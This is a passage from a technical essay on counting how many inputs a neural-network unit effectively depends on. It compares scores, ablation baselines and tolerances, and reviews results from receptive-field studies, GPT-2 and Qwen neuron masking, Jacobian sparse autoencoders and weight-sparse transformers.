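| x₅ | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 25.01 |

Each value in the variance column also equals the error from mean ablation and half the error from resampling. The squared weights equal the average squared slopes.

| Method | Count | Highest-ranked or selected inputs |
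|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 5 | all |
| Weights above a tenth of the largest | 1 | x₁ |
| Participation ratio, squared weights or slopes | 1.06 | x₁ |
| Participation ratio, variance shares | 3.04 | x₂, x₃ and x₄ (tied) |
| Participation ratio, mean or resample ablation | 3.04 | x₂, x₃ and x₄ (tied) |
| Participation ratio, zero ablation | 1.25 | x₅ |
| Smallest set with an error of at most 5% of the variance, others set to their means | 3 | x₂, x₃ and x₄ |
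| The same, but others set to zero | 4 | x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ |
| Smallest set with a root-mean-square error of at most 5% of the standard deviation | 5 | all |

The participation ratios for weights and zero ablation are 1.06 and 1.25, which both indicate one main input, but that input is different for each measure. x₁ has the largest weight score, while x₅ has the largest zero-ablation score because of its large mean. Each of these inputs accounts for only 0.3% of the output's variance, and keeping both while setting the rest to their means would explain less than 1% of it. A count is therefore much more informative when reported with the names of the inputs it refers to.

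Three of the rows are sensitive to small changes in their definitions. Four of the weights are at least a tenth of the largest, but only one is more than a tenth. The smallest set has three members if "5% error" refers to variance. If it refers to the standard deviation, the allowance is only 0.25% of the variance, and leaving out either x₁ or x₅ alone exceeds it. Replacing omitted inputs with zeros instead of their means adds x₅ to the set, because x₅ contributes a steady 5 and the prediction is too low on every example without it.

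With variance as the score, the choice of effective number hardly matters for this unit. The exponential of the entropy is 3.11, the participation ratio is 3.04 and one over the largest share is 3.02. For the long-tail unit, the same formulas gave 63.2, 4.0 and 2. The choice of formula matters most when many weak inputs add up to a large share.

With an added bias of −50 and a ReLU, the unit's pre-activation has a mean of −45 and a standard deviation of 1.74. The mean is about 26 standard deviations below zero, so the output is practically always 0. A count based on the output's variance is therefore 0. Counts based on the weights or on the pre-activation's variance stay the same, as they did for the earlier units that never fire.

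Effective numbers can't represent this case, because no Hill number is below 1. Calculating shares of the output's variance would mean dividing by a number close to zero, which is how Hoyt and Owen got mean dimensions larger than the number of pixels. So it is necessary to check that the output varies before calculating any shares.

### What to report

The most useful summary is a curve of the kind that Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, which ranks the inputs by a stated score and shows, for each k, the share of the output's variance that the top k inputs explain. For the five-input unit ranked by variance, the curve reaches 33%, 66%, 99.3%, 99.7% and 100%, so three inputs are enough for most purposes. For the long-tail unit, it jumps to 50% at the first input and then rises in a straight line to 100% at the last. The curve shows both the strong input and the long tail, whereas any single number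 leaves one of them out. Leinster recommends plotting Hill numbers at every order for similar reasons, because it makes it harder to pick the measure that best supports a desired conclusion.

When inputs interact or are correlated, adding up their individual scores can give badly wrong totals, so one has to measure each point on the curve by testing the inputs in that set together. For example, if a unit computes the product x₁x₂ of two independent ±1 inputs, the curve goes from 0% with one input to 100% with both.

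There is a precedent for this in research on circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a task. They did not want the choice of a cutoff to decide which method did best, so they measure circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. At each size they calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

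where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. They then summarise the curve in two ways. The area under it rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any difference from the full model, including better performance.

These areas are suitable for comparing methods on the same model, as Mueller and colleagues do, but less suitable for comparing units with different numbers of inputs. When the horizontal axis is the fraction of inputs kept, the area under the long-tail unit's curve is 0.75, and adding 1,001 inputs with no effect raises it to 0.87. For a linear unit with independent inputs, the area is equivalent to the Gini index, which is twice the area minus 1.

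A single number can still be useful in a summary if it comes with the score that ranked the inputs, the baseline that replaced the omitted ones, the distribution of examples, and the tolerance. For the five-input unit, one could write, "The top three inputs by variance contribution leave 0.7% of the output's variance unexplained on the stated distribution when the other two are set to their means, which is within the 5% tolerance." If the summary said only "this unit depends on three inputs," readers couldn't tell why another researcher had found one, four or five.

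Changing the baseline can reverse a comparison between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score performs worse on held-out examples. In the Greater-Than task, this happened for 4.4% of pairs of candidate circuits when the removed components had resampled values, and for 53.4% when they were set to zero. But in the task about John and Mary, where candidates were compared with a reference circuit, zeros gave a lower rate than means (3.9% against 33.9%).

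Knittel and Pfister already state their score, baseline and text sample. They plot correlation and AUROC against the percentage of inputs kept, but a reader cannot get the unexplained variance directly from those curves.

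## What has been counted in trained networks

Researchers have counted pixels, neurons, learned features and single weights as the inputs of a unit. Their counts range from a few connections to tens of thousands of components, partly because the networks and definitions differ.

### Pixels behind a convolutional unit

An early case comes from convolutional networks, which process images. Each unit takes its inputs from a small square window of the layer below, so a unit several layers up can respond only to a limited square of pixels, called its receptive field. With n layers of k × k windows, this square is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Twenty layers of 3 × 3 windows give a width of 41, so the exact count is 41² = 1,681 pixels.

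In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) asked how many of the pixels in a unit's receptive field have a non-negligible effect on its output. They scored each pixel by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to it, which requires no baseline. In the simplest case, where every weight is 1 and there is no nonlinearity, the derivative is the number of paths from the pixel to the unit. This number is one for a corner pixel and very large for a pixel near the centre.

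The paths spread out like random walks, so after many layers their numbers form a bell curve around the centre. The curve's variance in each direction is n(k² − 1)/12, so its width grows as √n. The receptive field's width grows as n, so the share of it that matters shrinks as 1/√n. With random weights, the typical size of the derivatives follows the same kind of curve. In simulated networks of different depths, the best-fitting exponents were 0.56 for the curve's width and −0.43 for the share, close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5.

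In these simulations, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel if its value exceeded 4.55% of the centre's. They describe this cutoff as two standard deviations, but a bell curve is at 13.5% of its peak at that distance and falls to 4.55% at about 2.5 standard deviations. The bell curve gives the following counts for the twenty-layer network with equal weights. The last two rows apply if the pixels vary independently and by the same amount.

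| Definition | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Any effect at all | 1,681 |
| Derivative above 4.55% of the centre's | about 260 |
| Derivative above 13.5% of the centre's | about 170 |
| Smallest set leaving 5% of the variance unexplained | about 125 |
| Participation ratio of the variance shares | about 84 |

The scaling result holds for all of these thresholds and summaries. Every count below the first row grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas the exact count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

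Training changes the count. When Luo and colleagues trained a network to label the parts of street scenes, the effective field of its units grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150, or from about 3% to about 7% of the full receptive field, a square 505 pixels wide. The effective field also grew in a network that classified small photographs, but it still didn't fill the 32-pixel-wide images, even though the full receptive field was 74 pixels wide. The theory therefore describes untrained networks better than trained ones. Both networks let signals bypass layers through skip connections, which make the effective field smaller. Skipping pixels between layers or spacing out the pixels in each window makes it larger.

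### Components behind a feed-forward neuron

In language models, Knittel and Pfister ask a similar question about neurons. As described earlier, the inputs are the earlier neurons and the dimensions of the attention outputs, and the score for component s is its variance contribution to the target neuron's pre-activation:

relevance of s = (w·uₛ)² × variance of (cₛ/Z)

Here w·uₛ is the virtual weight, cₛ is the component's activation and Z is the normalising divisor. The variance is the same for every target neuron, so one pass over a sample of text is enough to score all pairs.

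They tested every feed-forward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons. For each neuron, they kept the embeddings and the most relevant components, up to a chosen percentage, and mean-ablated the rest with Z frozen. They measured success by the correlation between the true and recomputed pre-activations, and by the AUROC for telling whether the neuron's output exceeds 0.5.

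Both measures are consistently high when 10% or more of the components are retained. With 5% retained, the AUROC is still above 0.9 in most layers. Results vary more between layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the middle layers do noticeably worse than the early and late ones.

Recomputed pre-activations can meet an AUROC standard of 0.9 while leaving half of the variance in the true ones unexplained. This happens if, for example, a neuron is active on 5% of tokens and its true and recomputed pre-activations are jointly normal with a correlation of about 0.71. Leaving only 5% of the variance unexplained would require a correlation of about 0.975, which would generally mean keeping more components.

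A neuron with random weights would also show some concentration. If the virtual weights follow a normal distribution and all components vary independently and by the same amount, the top 10% of components account for 44% of the variance, and the top 5% for 28%. Under the earlier assumptions, these sets would reach AUROCs of about 0.88 and 0.81. The trained neurons do better than this with their top 5%, but part of their advantage may come from the embeddings, which are always present, and from differences in how much the components vary.

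In a different control, Knittel and Pfister keep the trained weights but select the components at random. When 25% of the components remain, the AUROC in the middle layer of each model drops to between roughly 0.7 and 0.86. (The calculation above gives about 0.8 for a set that holds 25% of the variance.) The choice of components therefore matters a great deal, but finding out how much of the concentration is due to training would require repeating the test on a model with random weights.

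Knittel and Pfister also tested the two parts of the relevance score separately in the middle layers. Ranking by the size of the virtual weight alone did nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding the activation variances helped visibly, especially when few components remained. They suggest that the variances differ more between components in these two models. Ranking by variance alone, which selects the same components for every target neuron, did much worse in all five models, so different neurons do rely on different components.

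When 15% of the components remain, a disproportionate share of them usually come from the layers just before the target. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost none come from the first attention layer.

### From percentages to counts

Even a small percentage can be thousands of components. For a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, there are 33,792 earlier neurons. All 12 attention layers also count, because the last one runs before the last feed-forward layer, and they add 12 × 768 = 9,216 dimensions. The total is 43,008 components, and 10% of that is about 4,300. The table gives the corresponding figures for each model.

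| Model | Residual stream coordinates | Upstream components | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 43,008 | 2,150 | 4,301 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 118,784 | 5,939 | 11,878 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 225,280 | 11,264 | 22,528 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 377,600 | 18,880 | 37,760 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 133,376 | 6,669 | 13,338 |

The same percentage also corresponds to different numbers of components at different depths. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the only components are 768 attention dimensions, so 1% is about eight. In the third layer, 10% is 845 components, more than the number of stream coordinates. In the last layer, 10% is 5.6 times the number of stream coordinates in GPT-2 small and 23.6 times in GPT-2 XL.

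The sets are sparse relative to the full list of components, and they are specific to each neuron. But the neuron reads only 768 or 1,600 coordinates, so a list of 4,300 or 37,800 components does not describe its input more briefly. Knittel and Pfister hope that their method will identify pathways simple enough for people to inspect. A list of thousands is far from that, given that *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* predicts obvious gains only below about 20 connections.

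The comparison with coordinates isn't entirely fair, because each coordinate mixes contributions from many components and is a poor guide to where a signal came from. Someone tracing a circuit can use the ranking to rule out most candidates. "Selective" would describe the finding better than "sparse", since neurons were shown to draw much more on some components than on others, which doesn't establish that they draw on only a few.

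The word fits better if one counts only components active on a given token. Knittel and Pfister tested this by replacing each upstream activation below the 95th percentile for its layer with the average value of inactive neurons, and the results hardly changed. By the earlier estimate, about 0.5% of neurons are both in the set and active, which is about 170 for a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small. This may be an underestimate, because the relevance score favours components whose activations vary a lot, and those may be active more often than most. The active neurons also change from token to token, so explaining the neuron's behaviour in general still requires the whole list.

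The neuron-level tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B cover only the gate, so the count leaves out the neuron's second weighted sum. If that sum depends mostly on other components, the full neuron could depend on up to twice as many.

### Masking every neuron at once

A set that reproduces one neuron closely enough might still be inadequate for the whole model, because small errors in many neurons can build up. Knittel and Pfister therefore applied the masks to all feed-forward neurons in all layers at once, so that errors from one layer carried over into the next, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction error.

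Keeping a random 75% of the connections made predictions noticeably worse, while keeping the most relevant 75% hardly affected them. Perplexity rose under every method as fewer connections were kept. Knittel and Pfister looked for the point where it starts to rise faster and relevance starts to lose its advantage over ranking by variance alone. They found it between 10% and 5% of connections in GPT-2 small and medium, at around 15% in GPT-2 large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they masked both parts of each gated neuron.

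For a last-layer neuron, 15% is about 56,600 components in GPT-2 XL, compared with 2,150 to 4,300 for the range in GPT-2 small. The larger model thus needs a larger share of a much longer list of components. This could happen even if its neurons don't depend on more inputs, because errors pass through 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and only 12 in GPT-2 small, so the same error per neuron may degrade the output more.

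Knittel and Pfister call their percentages upper bounds, since a better score might find smaller sets. The bounds apply only at the accuracy that the sets achieved, so they don't limit the count at a stricter tolerance. The tests also show only that the sets are sufficient, not that they are necessary. The neuron-level tests don't cover indirect effects, because masking an upstream neuron leaves in place any effect it has on the target through the components in between. The perplexity test lets changes spread through the network, but perplexity is an average over text, so it can miss damage to particular tasks. All the models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and all the text comes from one collection.

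### Derivatives between learned features

Two projects have counted connections between learned features instead of neurons, and trained the features to have few connections. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied single feed-forward layers in three open language models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a layer's input and another on its output. In their main experiments, each autoencoder has 32 active features per token, so each token has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of one active input feature and one active output feature.

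For each pair of active input and output features, Farnik and colleagues compute the derivative of the output feature with respect to the input feature. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian. Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both autoencoders plus a penalty proportional to the summed absolute derivatives. Because the derivatives between active features are rarely exactly zero, they count those above a small threshold, such as 0.01. They divide this count by 32, the number of active output features, to get the average number of inputs per active output feature. If 10% of the derivatives exceed the threshold, each active output feature has about three inputs on average for that token.

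The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives compared with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The count could fall this way if all the derivatives shrank by the same factor, without the dependence becoming more concentrated. Farnik and colleagues checked for this with a series of norms, some of which depend on all the derivatives and others mainly on the largest. The largest derivatives stayed roughly the same while the total fell, so most of the change was an increase in concentration.

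A fixed threshold is still awkward for comparing models. After training with the penalty, the median connection has an average absolute derivative of 0.0087 in the layer examined in the smallest model and 0.0007 in the layer from the largest. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore close to the median in the smallest model and about 14 times the median in the largest. A participation ratio would avoid this problem because it doesn't change when all the derivatives shrink by the same factor.

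A large derivative also doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Two examples from Farnik and colleagues have derivatives of up to 0.40 and 0.33, but the input feature's activation reaches 19.4 in the first and only 0.57 in the second. Multiplying derivative by activation gives contributions of at most 7.7 and 0.19. These connections are nearly equal when counted by derivative, but their effects under zero ablation would be very different.

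The opposite error, a small derivative with a large effect, is less common. To test for it, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1 (their median activation was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in output with the derivative. The two closely matched in 97.7% of pairs. Most of the exceptions had a derivative near zero but a large change in output, typically because lowering the input pushed the output feature past the point where it switches off. The exceptions are about 2% of pairs, or some 20 per token, which could matter if the count is only a few dozen.

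They also ran the control missing from the neuron study by repeating the training on a transformer with random weights. Derivatives were more concentrated in the trained transformer than in the random one, with or without the penalty, and the penalty had a much larger effect in the trained one. This is good evidence that training gives the model some structure of this kind, although ordinary autoencoders reveal only a little of it.

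The penalty required only modest extra computation. For the smallest model, training a pair of autoencoders with the penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder. At moderate penalty strengths, reconstruction and the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary autoencoders, and the features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability. Performance declined markedly at higher strengths, almost entirely in the autoencoder for the layer's output.

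### Fixed connections between learned features

The inputs included in the Jacobian count can differ from token to token, so an output feature with three inputs on any one token could have hundreds over a whole corpus. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* uses a stricter definition, in which two features are either always or never connected.

The features come from dictionaries trained at every layer of the smallest Pythia model, one for the attention output and one that helps reconstruct the outputs of feed-forward layers. Each virtual weight between features has an on/off switch, and training penalises the number of switches that are on. The features must then reproduce the model's activations through the remaining connections. A feature's count is the number of its incoming switches that are on, so it needs no threshold afterwards. Removed connections contribute zero, and the tolerance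 is the reconstruction error one is willing to accept.

Ordinary features do poorly by this standard because of the long tail of weak dependencies described at the start. Training for few connections removes the tail, but reconstruction error rose as the number of connections fell. The error was also high with every connection in place, because errors in early layers compound in later ones. Many features never became active. This was partly a general problem with the training, since ordinary dictionaries also had inactive features, but more features were inactive when the model ran on its restricted connections.

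One feature that fires on capitalised words after "of" kept connections to 169 of the 16,384 features upstream of it. That is only about 1%, but still too many to read one by one. Most of the 169 seemed to fire on "of" in different contexts. A dictionary with a single feature for "of" might have reduced the count to a few without changing the model's computation. The count therefore depends on how finely the dictionary divides up the inputs, as well as on the model.

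This count, like Knittel and Pfister's, leaves out the model's initial embeddings. They contribute directly to every feature, and this contribution has no switches.

The post presents these results as preliminary and notes that the largest virtual weights between ordinary features might have been about as informative, which its author had not checked.

### Networks trained with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* imposes sparsity on the language model itself. After each training step, it sets all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, and it gradually reduces the number of entries kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A training rule usually keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron or attention channel, so that fewer of them stop working altogether. The lowest exact counts therefore partly reflect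 this rule.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that perform 20 simple tasks, including the quotation-mark task described at the start. They defined nodes as individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and edges as the nonzero weights between nodes. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible and set every other node to its average activation over the general training text. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

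A lower target loss requires a circuit with more edges. Before measuring the loss, the researchers rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to correct for poor calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Without the correction, some circuits would probably need more nodes to reach the same loss. The edge counts exclude the models' table of direct predictions from each token to the next, which has no sparsity constraint.

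The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges after some manual pruning. Its main parts, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Understanding what these parts do on all text requires considering the other 32 as well. The 41 edges average about ten per part, which the researchers think is few enough that one could understand the circuit without data from the task.

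The gap is wider for a circuit that tracks how deeply Python lists are nested. A simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers simplified the circuit by removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide real complexity. It also raises the problem of duplicate inputs again.

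Two results besides the keep-only test support the view that these circuits reflect how the models work. First, removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that circuit's task. Second, the researchers used their account of the nesting circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

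But the researchers say their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct, and replaces supposedly irrelevant ones with values from randomly chosen examples. In early experiments, the replacement requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so a count based on it would probably have been higher. The researchers still argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look much smaller than they are, because unusual activations should harm performance more often than they help.

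Replacing activations with values from a paired prompt would have given a misleadingly good result. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. The researchers found good scores much easier to get this way, but found the circuits unsatisfying.

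Models with sparse weights take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce frontier models. To partly work around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations at each layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to output a single quote. The two models evidently represent the quotation mark in related ways, but the ordinary model may still compute that representation from thousands of inputs.
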